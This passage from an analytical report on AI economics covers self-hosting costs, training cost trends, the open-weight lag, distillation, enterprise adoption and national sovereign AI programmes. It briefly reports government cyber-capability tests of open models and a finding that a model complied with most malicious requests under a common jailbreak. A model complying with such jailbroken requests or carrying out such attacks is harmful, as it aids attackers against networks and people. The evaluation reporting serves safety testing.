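The single server and its engineers cost about $680,000 a year, no matter how much the firm uses the server. They are cheaper than Fable 5.2 if the firm uses more than 19 per cent of the server's capacity, and cheaper than GPT-6 Sol above 77 per cent. To match DeepSeek's own price for V4 Pro, the server would have to run at 113 per cent of its capacity, which is impossible. With ten servers and four engineers, the thresholds fall to 10 per cent for Fable 5.2, 41 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and 60 per cent for V4 Pro.

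Comparing the cost of self-hosting with the cost of Fable makes self-hosting look like better value than it is, because the firm would be replacing Fable with a weaker model. A hosted open-weight model is a fairer comparison, and a small user pays more to self-host than to use one. The added control may be worth the extra cost to a hospital or a ministry with confidential information to protect.

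Most offices would also struggle to keep a server busy. A 40-hour working week covers only 24 per cent of the hours they pay for, so they would need work that can run overnight, such as sorting documents. This is why the self-hosted model in the Pegatron trial was cheaper than Claude only when others shared its chips.

The largest open-weight models need more than one such server. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, but a server with eight H100s has only 0.64 terabytes of memory. One copy therefore needs three servers, which cost about $840,000 a year before salaries.

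Buying chips can be cheaper than renting them for a steady user. Spheron, which sells computing capacity, puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $35,000. Renting one for a year at $2.95 to $3.99 an hour costs about the same, so a buyer who keeps the chip busy could begin to save money in the second year. The buyer also has to pay for the rest of the server, the network, power, cooling and maintenance.

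At these prices, one rented server and one engineer cost about $480,000 a year, close to the 0.5 million assumed for the standby in the earlier decision rule. A firm that gets 100 million a year from AI might need several servers, though. The earlier doubt about standbys that rely on rented chips seems justified, because SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100s without a long contract as sold out from February to April 2026, when there was no emergency.

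### Fine-tuning and training

Fine-tuning a small model for one narrow job is cheap. A week on the server above costs about $5,400, and preparing good examples and tests will often cost more than that. A national project costs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that tuning an open-weight model for a country's languages and priorities would cost single-digit millions of dollars. They estimate tens to low hundreds of millions for the machines to run models for government and critical services, and tens of millions a year for the people to test and operate them. These figures are rough orders of magnitude, but most middle-sized states could afford them.

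Training a frontier model costs far more. Woodward and Rogoyski report estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a training programme in 2026, and projections of one to three billion per model by late 2027. Chips account for half to two-thirds of development costs and research staff for much of the rest. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

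The leading developers own much more than one such cluster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. Renting that many at $2.95 an hour would cost about $44 billion a year, if that many were available. A developer needs this capacity to serve customers and run experiments as well as to train models, so becoming a frontier developer costs far more than one successful training run.

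The final training run for a good open-weight model can be cheap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, according to Epoch AI. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, the run would take about four million chip-hours, or $12 million at $2.95 an hour. By the same method, GPT-5 would have cost about $135 million. OpenAI released it less than six months earlier, and it scores only slightly higher on Epoch's index of general ability. Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5's training computation speculative, and neither cost estimate includes salaries, data or failed experiments.

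### The two cost trends

The cost of training a frontier model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Meanwhile, better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability about every eight months, a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year, not counting gains from cheaper and faster chips.

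Suppose a frontier training run costs $300 million today. A year from now, a follower could reproduce the model for about $106 million, while a new frontier run would cost between $720 million and $1.05 billion. Three years from now, reproducing today's model would cost about $13 million, and a new frontier run would cost between $4 billion and $13 billion.

A model one year old therefore costs a seventh to a tenth as much as the current frontier model. But the price of staying one year behind rises as fast as the price of leading, because last year's model is itself more expensive every year. If frontier costs multiply by g a year and the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of a, a follower with a constant budget falls behind by a further

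ln g ÷ (ln g + ln a)

years every year. With g between 2.4 and 3.5 and a at 2.8, that is about half a year. The follower's models keep improving, at roughly half the leaders' pace. A state that announces a fixed budget for a national model should expect this even if the project goes well.

Both trends could change. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that shortages of power, capital and data may be slowing the growth of frontier training. The halving time comes from a 2024 study of older models. A follower also benefits from better methods only if it learns of them or discovers them itself, and developers publish less than they once did.

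Prices for finished models fall too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 within two months of Fable 5 and sells it for half of Fable 5's original price. Opus 5 is also better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. As rental prices fall, a server has to do more work to pay for itself. A firm that buys chips to avoid today's price for Fable may see that price drop sharply before it recovers what it spent.

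A lasting halt also becomes harder to enforce as the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls. If governments banned models above today's frontier, and methods kept improving at the same rate, a model that costs $300 million to train now would cost $13 million three years later. Far more states and firms could then afford to reach the limit and go past it. A limit on computing power would have to keep falling to have the same effect. Progress in methods might slow during a halt, since much of it comes from experiments at the leading companies, but it would be unwise to count on this.

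### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time since a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026, with longer lags in particular subjects. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

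| Tester | Open-weight model | Subject | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General ability | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | The best models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General ability | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Several, September 2026 | Assembling furniture from photos | About 7 |
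| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched closed models about two months older, while in CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was eight months older. On a well-known public programming test, V4 Pro solved 74 per cent of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 78 per cent. The private results deserve more weight because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public tests.

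A short lag can also hide a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that when GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on an index of general ability in June, a closed model had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 had just scored 60, and a lag measured in months takes time to reflect such a jump at the frontier.

Kimi K3 is the best-documented case. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested its hacking skills and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It earned points for each stage on the way to running its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent. But it never managed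 to run its own code on the target, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, and a real network would be harder to attack.

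These results cover only hacking, and the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. In July, a state that wanted to protect its networks with an open-weight model would therefore have had a useful tool, but the tool would have missed the most dangerous flaws that a closed model could exploit.

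That limit may not have lasted long. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser before users received the updates, at about $1,000 each. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the ordinary coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) is more sceptical, arguing that closed models are still more robust than open ones with similar test scores, in ways the tests don't capture well. The high share of repairs in Pegatron's trial is consistent with this.

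### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about one-eleventh of the computing power, if Epoch's estimates are right. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, it would have fallen by only about 40 per cent between the two releases. Distillation is one possible reason for the rest of the reduction.

To distill a stronger model, a follower sends it questions, discards answers that fail a check, and trains its own model to produce the good ones. This skips much of the trial and error that taught the stronger model to answer well. At list prices, sending Fable 5.2 a million questions of 1,000 tokens each would cost $8,000, and answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000. A million worked examples from human experts at $50 each would cost $50 million. Distillation makes catching up cheaper, but the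 follower still needs a capable base model and the chips to train it.

Developers of closed models resist this copying because they pay for the research while a competitor sells much of the benefit at a lower price. They also worry about safety, since a copy can acquire a model's dangerous skills without its safeguards. They forbid customers, in their terms of service, to train competing models on the answers, and they block suspicious accounts and hide much of the model's reasoning. These rules are hard to enforce because a copier can spread its questions over many accounts and look like an ordinary heavy user. The developers' complaint is also less sympathetic because they trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing without asking.

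The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on the hardest attacks. This is plausible because Anthropic's safeguards send many hacking questions to weaker models, so a developer copying Anthropic's models would collect few good examples of advanced attacks. But the test scores can't show how Moonshot trained the model.

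A follower can't take the lead through distillation alone, because it can copy only the answers that a developer already provides. If developers limited their best models to a few trusted customers, as Anthropic first did with Mythos, followers would have much less to learn from. A halt that stopped new releases would have a similar effect, though followers could keep learning from the models already on sale.

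### Costs that the accounts leave out

Security is an easy cost to overlook. The developer of a closed model watches for misuse and updates its filters, but an organisation that hosts open weights has to do this itself. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models, but a public service using it would still need its own filters and tests.

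Reliability costs money too. A firm with only one server loses service when that server fails. Adding a spare at the same price would raise the level of use at which hosting costs less than Fable 5.2 from 19 to 27 per cent. Small mistakes in setting up a model can also make it worse without anyone noticing. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests to check that it was running V4 Pro correctly, and few companies will be as careful.

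Owning or leasing hardware also carries the risk that nobody will need it. SemiAnalysis's index of H100 rental prices fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, so anyone who had locked in the earlier price was paying more than twice the market rate. One-year contract prices later rose, from between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025 to between $2.10 and $2.70 in April 2026, which benefited firms that had already signed. A ministry with 80 chips can't spread this risk over thousands of customers as a large cloud company can.

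Renting also has drawbacks beyond the price. Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default to monitor safety, though eligible customers can avoid this. Its filters can also interrupt legitimate security or medical research, and researchers who want looser filters must apply for them.

Self-hosters also depend on others to pay for the next open-weight model. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble, possibly before the end of 2026. In late November, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and lengthen the gap between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year or more.

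## How firms choose between buying and building

Stanford HAI reports that about 88 per cent of organisations now use AI. Most of their spending on models goes to a few closed developers, but open-weight models have grown very quickly since spring 2026. Estimates of the open-weight share range from 4 to 78 per cent, depending on what researchers count.

### Shares of use and of spending

The lowest figure comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and it paid the polling company Morning Consult to survey about 400 American decision-makers in September. As 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports, open models' share of American companies' tokens rose from 11 to 19 per cent in a year, while their share of spending on models fell from 6 to 4 per cent. The reason is price. A million tokens cost about $0.13 on average with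 open models and $0.70 with closed ones, so the open share of spending is

(0.19 × 0.13) ÷ (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 0.04

According to Menlo, Anthropic alone took 55 per cent of what companies spent on model APIs. Menlo has a financial interest in Anthropic looking strong, but datasets from firms without that interest also show most of the money going to closed models.

The growth reversed an earlier decline in open models' share of companies' AI work. That share fell from 19 to 13 per cent in the six months before Menlo's mid-2025 survey, while closed models handled the other 87 per cent, according to BigDATAwire. By the end of that year the open share was 11 per cent. According to stateofai.pages.dev, the decline had more to do with the lack of support, the difficulty of proving compliance and the cost of running the machines than with the models' quality.

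Open-weight models have much higher shares on gateways, services that let a customer's software reach many developers' models through one connection. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78 per cent of its tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, and attributes the growth to open models becoming good enough to run agents. On the gateway run by Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, the open-weight share rose from 11 per cent in April to more than 70 per cent in October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). At Databricks, a data company with large corporate customers, the share rose from 7.3 per cent in July to 30.9 per cent in early November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).

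Two other figures are shares of users instead of tokens. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) found that only one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June. In 2025, the investor Tunguz surveyed about 375 people who build AI products, and 70 per cent described their strategy as mostly or entirely open.

| Source and date | What it counts | Open-weight share |
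|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | Tokens through its gateway | 78 per cent |
| OpenRouter, late 2026 | Money spent through its gateway | Just over 25 per cent |
| Tunguz, 2025 | Teams with a mostly or entirely open strategy | 70 per cent |
| Le Monde Informatique on Databricks, November 2026 | Tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts | 31 per cent |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | American companies' tokens | 19 per cent |
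| Constellation Research on Vercel, June 2026 | Enterprise customers with at least one open model | About 12 per cent |
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | American companies' spending on models | 4 per cent |

Agents account for much of the difference between measures of open-model use. They reread so much text that the average agent request on OpenRouter carried 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for a person's request. A single firm running agents on a cheap open model all night can therefore use more tokens than hundreds of offices. This is how open models could handle 29 per cent of Vercel's tokens in June while seven out of eight enterprise customers used no open models.

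Gateways also attract customers who like to switch between models. A company with a large direct contract with Anthropic doesn't need OpenRouter. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) estimates that OpenRouter carried only 1 to 2 per cent of the world's tokens in February. The definitions differ too. Vercel counts only four open-weight developers, all of them Chinese, and Databricks leaves out models it doesn't host.

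Downloads are the least informative measure. A company can download a model once and use it for years, while an automated test may fetch the same file every night.

Most of this open-weight use is also renting. Someone who uses Kimi through OpenRouter holds no weights and owns no chips, though they can easily change hosts because OpenRouter lists 131 companies that run models. Menlo's figures on further training are a closer measure of how many firms build. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that only 10 per cent of AI developers at the surveyed companies had trained a model further for their own use, up from 6 per cent in 2025. Of that 10 per cent, 91 per cent relied on outside partners, so only about one developer in a hundred adapted a model without help.

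### The House chairs' report on Chinese models

In Menlo's survey, Chinese developers receive 89 per cent of American companies' spending on open models. Moonshot's Kimi receives 61 per cent and Meta's Llama 7 per cent. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on why American companies choose Chinese models. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

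The chairs found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier, and because American developers offer no comparable models to download. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees had seen, behind six Chinese models. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading website for open models.

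Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on a US provider's machines. One helps answer about 80,000 messages a day from guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has used 25 Chinese model families, at a cost of at least $5,000 each. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that sales figures would not include either company's use of these models, because neither has paid a Chinese developer.

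The chairs wrote the report to change policy. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". The report's 12 recommendations include a national programme to build American open-weight models and a ban on Chinese ones in federal contract work. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) had already quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven, but the Chinese state owns the newspaper. The facts about the three companies come from the companies themselves and are probably reliable. The threat assessments are harder to check because some rest on classified briefings.

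The report compares Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American phone carriers installed and that Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. DoorDash's evidence fits this comparison poorly, because most of its models would be easier to remove than radios that carriers had to climb towers to reach. The company estimated that one model, embedded in a larger system, would take up to six months to replace, but that it could drop most of the others almost immediately.

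The chairs' case is stronger on two other points. Companies can build a Chinese model into their products without telling customers, so customers may not know they depend on one. Licence terms can also worsen with new versions, since some recent Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

A ban on Chinese models would make the companies that use them more dependent on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which could then charge more. An American model may replace the Chinese ones. In October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open model, according to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*.

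### Companies that trained or hosted their own models

**Cursor** had the clearest reason to build its own model. Its coding tool ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell coding tools. They charge flat monthly rates that Cursor can hardly match while paying them by the token. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) calls an in-house model a strategic necessity for Cursor.

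Cursor released that model, Composer 2, in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Within a day or so, an outside developer found that it was Kimi K2.5. The Kimi licence requires large commercial products to display the model's name prominently, and some Moonshot employees complained in posts they later deleted. Moonshot then confirmed that Cursor had permission through Fireworks AI, an American company that rents out computers for training and running such models.

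Cursor trained Kimi further on code, then had it attempt programming tasks in a simulated copy of Cursor's own tool and reinforced the attempts that succeeded. The resulting model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, up from 44.2 for the previous Composer. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. A company's own test is weak evidence, but *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that an independent index later ranked the next version, Composer 2.5, third among coding agents. It costs $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, a tenth of the price of Opus 4.6.

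So the project achieved its aim, though Cursor still needed Fireworks' machines, and many of its users still wanted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models inside the tool. handyai reports in *Model Drop* that Cursor plans a larger model with ten times the computing power, on machines belonging to SpaceXAI. A customer that wanted better terms from its suppliers is becoming another developer of large models that would have to agree to a halt.

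**Microsoft** took the same path with far more money. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and built its Copilot assistants on OpenAI's models. In August 2025 it released its own language model, MAI-1-preview, trained on about 15,000 H100 chips. The model ranked thirteenth at launch in a public vote on the quality of chatbots' answers. A new contract with OpenAI in October let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence on its own and keep its rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has described the goal as self-sufficiency. But Microsoft was also adding outside suppliers while it built its own models, and had brought Anthropic's Claude into Copilot a month before the new contract.

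Firms that build their own frontier models can still buy access to others. Meta has trained language models for years, but its staff used 73.7 trillion tokens in 30 days, as tracked by an internal leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", according to Activant Capital. The name suggests that many of those tokens went through Claude, a competitor's model.

**HSBC**, a British bank, announced in December 2025 that it would host commercial models from the French developer Mistral on its own systems, for work such as financial analysis and translation. This keeps clients' records inside the bank, which must answer to regulators for them. HSBC expected to save staff time but published no measured result. It licenses the models and gets new versions from Mistral under a contract of several years, so the arrangement protects its data much better than its supply of models.

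**Character.AI**, an American company whose chatbots play invented characters, trained its own models from the start but later gave this up. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hire its founders. That autumn the interim chief executive told the *Financial Times* that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very large start-up. Character.AI switched to other developers' models and kept only the later stages of training, which shape how its characters talk. This division of labour is close to Cursor's. Cost may not be the only reason for the change, since the company had just lost its founders and part of its research team.

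### Stated motives against behaviour

Companies mention cost most often. Andy Fang, a co-founder of DoorDash, said that a Moonshot model gave "better quality" at a "cheaper cost" (Fortune, 2026). Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, praised Qwen as "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, 2025). Chesky also complained that OpenAI's software for connecting ChatGPT to other systems wasn't ready for Airbnb's needs. Airbnb used 13 models at the time, including OpenAI's and Google's, according to ciw.news' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*.

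Their behaviour supports this for routine work. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's cheapest model processed more tokens in July than any other model on Vercel's gateway. But Anthropic received 65 per cent of the spending while processing 30 per cent of the tokens, at an average price 4.4 times that of all other developers. Customers evidently buy the cheapest model that can do a job, and they judged that coding agents needed an expensive one.

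A firm that cares only about cost doesn't need open weights. On Databricks' own programming tasks, OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both succeeded 89.1 per cent of the time, but Luna cost an average of $0.05 per task and Opus $1.62. The open-weight share at Databricks reached about 33 per cent in September, then settled at around 31 per cent while OpenAI was cutting its prices heavily. Le Monde Informatique cautions that this doesn't prove the cuts were the cause, but it is what one would expect if many customers had switched to open-weight models for the price and could switch back.

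Control of data is a weaker motive than companies suggest, at least for the use that outsiders can measure. Nearly all the open-weight traffic in these datasets runs on a third party's computers. Airbnb's arrangement keeps its customers' messages out of China but still sends them to an American provider. However, gateway data doesn't cover models that hospitals or banks run on their own machines, so it leaves out the organisations that care most about secrecy.

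Few companies worry that their AI supplier is also a rival, but this worry pushes those that do furthest towards building their own models. Menlo estimates that the largest developers' coding tools earned about $24 billion of the $34 billion that companies spent on such software in 2026, up from $1 billion of roughly $4.4 billion a year earlier. Their share rose from about 23 to 71 per cent. Other sellers' combined revenue still nearly tripled, so the developers haven't destroyed the business of the customers they compete with. Airbnb and DoorDash, which sell holidays and meals, have much less to fear from Anthropic than Cursor does, and neither is training a model from scratch.

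The June export order tested how much companies worry about continuity of access. When Claude Fable 5 came back on 1 July, its daily use on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to the level before the order, and by the end of the month the model accounted for 13.2 per cent of all spending there. The cut-off didn't deter buyers from using the product. Nine in ten of the teams that used it in July were new to it. Vercel infers that the customers had changed, but Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days in June, so a full month would have brought in many new teams anyway.

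Companies seem to protect themselves from lock-in by adding suppliers. At Databricks, the share of customers using a single developer's models fell from 64 per cent in July to 28 per cent by 2 November. The measure exaggerates the change, since it counts every supplier a company has tried since 20 July, even once. Companies also sign shorter contracts. Battery Ventures' *State of Enterprise Tech Spending* (2026), a survey by another investor, found that 25 per cent of technology contracts now last 25 to 36 months, compared with 55 per cent in the past. These are easy ways to avoid lock-in. On Vercel's gateway, changing models takes one line of code, and models lose half their use in about six weeks (Cawley, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, 2026).

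Ordinary companies show little sign in the data of preparing for an order that covers all American developers. Their second and third suppliers are often American too. The large purchases of Chinese open weights would help under such an order, but most companies seem to have made them to save money.

Surveys of intentions suggest that firms will mix open and closed models more. EconoTimes' *58% of Executives Asked About Model Portfolios Expect More Open-Weight AI Use* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of the 259 executives surveyed by Capgemini, a consultancy that sells help with such changes, expected to use open-weight models more. Wang, Kahl and Xu surveyed 100 very large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and their *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (2026) describes a market dominated by a few closed developers. Both findings can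 be right. Patience argues that open weights limit what closed developers can charge even where open models win few customers, because every buyer can threaten to leave. Companies therefore have this bargaining power even if they don't own any AI themselves.

### Success rates of building and buying

The best-known evidence that internal projects fail more often comes from a July 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report draws on interviews at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of over 300 public AI projects. Tools that companies developed with an outside supplier reached regular use about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for tools they built themselves. If attempts of both kinds cost the same, a successful internal tool would have to be worth twice as much as a successful one developed with a supplier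 to justify the risk.

The difference is large, but the figures are weak evidence. The organisations reported their own results, and the sample is small. Companies tend to build what they can't buy, so internal projects may fail more often because they are harder. Reaching regular use doesn't mean a tool makes money, and the same researchers concluded that 95 per cent of organisations had got no measurable return from generative AI. Project NANDA also develops technology that lets AI agents from different suppliers work together, so it isn't a neutral judge of outside tools.

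Companies did shift toward buying, consistent with these success rates. They built 47 per cent of their AI applications themselves in 2024 and 24 per cent in 2025, according to figures from Menlo Ventures (2025) reproduced by Brainpool AI, which sells AI services. Menlo, which surveyed 495 decision-makers, invests in companies that sell such applications. The surveys also predate most of the improvement in coding agents, which may have made building cheaper.

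Neither study is mainly about who owns the model. A bank that writes its own software around a rented Claude counts as a builder, and one that buys a finished product based on Qwen counts as a buyer. The high failure rate is therefore evidence of the risk in software projects generally, and is of little use in deciding whether the bank should hold the weights. Cursor, which adapted a Chinese model on an American partner's machines, would be hard to place in either group.

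## What national AI programmes have spent and achieved

Few companies train their own models, but more and more governments pay for national ones. By June 2026, 67 countries other than the United States and China were backing at least one sovereign AI project. Ten of these countries accounted for about 90 per cent of the disclosed funding, and about half of the projects openly relied on an American company.

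### How researchers count sovereign AI

These figures come from the *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), a database that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in April and updated in August. A project qualifies if a government has formally committed money or resources to it, presents it as serving a national interest, and gets computing infrastructure, a model or a dataset from it. The index excludes governments that only buy access to a commercial model. CNAS set the minimum public contribution low, at $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data, so that poorer countries would appear too. A $4.2 million computing grant in Cape Town and Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion government cloud therefore each count as one project.

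The August update, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, lists 184 projects, of which 59 per cent build infrastructure, 32 per cent models and 9 per cent datasets. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. Between the two editions, the share of projects without a disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent. This may not mean that projects are becoming more independent, because a government that has just announced a data centre may not have chosen its supplier yet. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any national computing project outside China that uses no American technology.

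Governments launched 41 of the projects in the first half of 2026, down from 51 in the previous six months, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The data end in June, so nearly all of these launches came before that month's American export order. Governments already had reasons to worry about access, such as tariff disputes, and in February CNAS (2026) described many governments as hedging against new restrictions from Washington.

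Stanford HAI counts existing machines and models rather than plans. The number of AI supercomputers with full or partial public ownership in Europe and Central Asia rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. China had 85 and South Asia had 2. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, compares India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in detail. CSET uses official documents and leaders' statements to compare the strategies of five countries. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani 2026) assesses 12 countries and blocs on autonomy (control over AI) and resilience (the ability to sustain AI through a shock). A country with a large stock of foreign chips could be resilient for some years without being autonomous.

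These studies broadly agree that hardly any country can do without foreign technology, but they aren't independent of each other. Joshi uses CNAS's figures, and Woodward and Rogoyski use both sources.

### Money announced and money spent

CNAS warns that its totals combine announced plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. The totals are therefore a poor guide to what any country has bought.

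The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed total. According to Joshi, the UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI since the start of 2024, but that includes investments abroad, some of them in American firms. Abu Dhabi's government cloud is already running, with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips in a cloud region owned by the American company Oracle. Mistral borrowed $830 million for a French data centre with 13,800 Nvidia chips (SiliconANGLE, 2026), or about $60,000 per chip. At that price, 4,000 chips would cost $240 million, so most of Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion presumably pays for software, services and later expansion.

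Saudi Arabia's figures are mostly for plans. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the country's state-backed company HUMAIN intends to invest over $100 billion and build 2,200 megawatts of data centres.

The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion in public and private money through its InvestAI programme. Part of it would pay for four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI processors each. Together they would have fewer processors than Colossus 2, a single American site where SpaceXAI runs some 550,000. Before InvestAI, between 2013 and 2024, public bodies across Europe signed only about $3.7 billion of AI contracts, according to Stanford HAI. That figure excludes private investment, so it isn't directly comparable with the InvestAI target.

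Britain signed $1.6 billion of those contracts, more than Germany ($505 million) and France ($320 million) combined. Its most prominent sovereign AI project, Stargate UK, depended on the budget of a foreign company, OpenAI, which shelved it in 2026.

India has bought more computing power than it has announced. Its public computing facility had 38,000 chips in early 2026, all from American firms. India also has 11 projects in CNAS's index, more than any other country. A planned supercomputer would add computing power using Emirati money and American chips, and would operate under Indian law.

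South Korea set aside about $350 million for a contest to build a national model, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, SemiAnalysis, 2026). The country also announced $919 billion of data centres in July 2026. The business groups SK, GS and Naver are to build the first phase and may rent much of the capacity to Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Programme | Announced or planned | Spent, contracted or in place | Examples of models | Still imported |
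|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | A 5-gigawatt data-centre campus | About $148 billion reported since 2024, partly abroad | Falcon, Jais, K2 Think | American chips and clouds |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion | No comparable figure | ALLaM | American technology, including the base model for ALLaM |
| European Union | €200 billion, public and private | About $2.1 billion in public AI contracts across Europe outside Britain, 2013–2024 | Mistral's models, Minerva, ALIA | AI chips |
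| Britain | Stargate UK, now shelved | $1.6 billion in public AI contracts, 2013–2024 | 229 models of all kinds, public and private | AI chips |
| India | An Emirati-funded supercomputer | 38,000 chips | Sarvam, BharatGen | All 38,000 chips; much of its cloud capacity |
| South Korea | $3.5 billion for a frontier model from 2027; $919 billion of data centres | About $350 million budgeted for a contest | A.X K1, Motif 3 | Nvidia chips |

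Japan is hard to fit into the table because its large total in CNAS's index doesn't separate plans from spending. Woodward and Rogoyski say Japan aims to have fallback capability in chosen areas while staying in global supply chains. It is also one of the few countries trying to make its own advanced chips, through the company Rapidus.

### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's contest to build a domestic AI model is unusually informative because the government set a numerical target and tested the entries. When it launched the contest in June 2025, it wanted a model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading models. Fifteen groups of companies and universities applied, and five won support. The government planned to drop the weakest team every six months until two remained. In the first round, it rented computing power equal to about 3,000 H100 chips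 for three of the teams and spent about $45 million on data.

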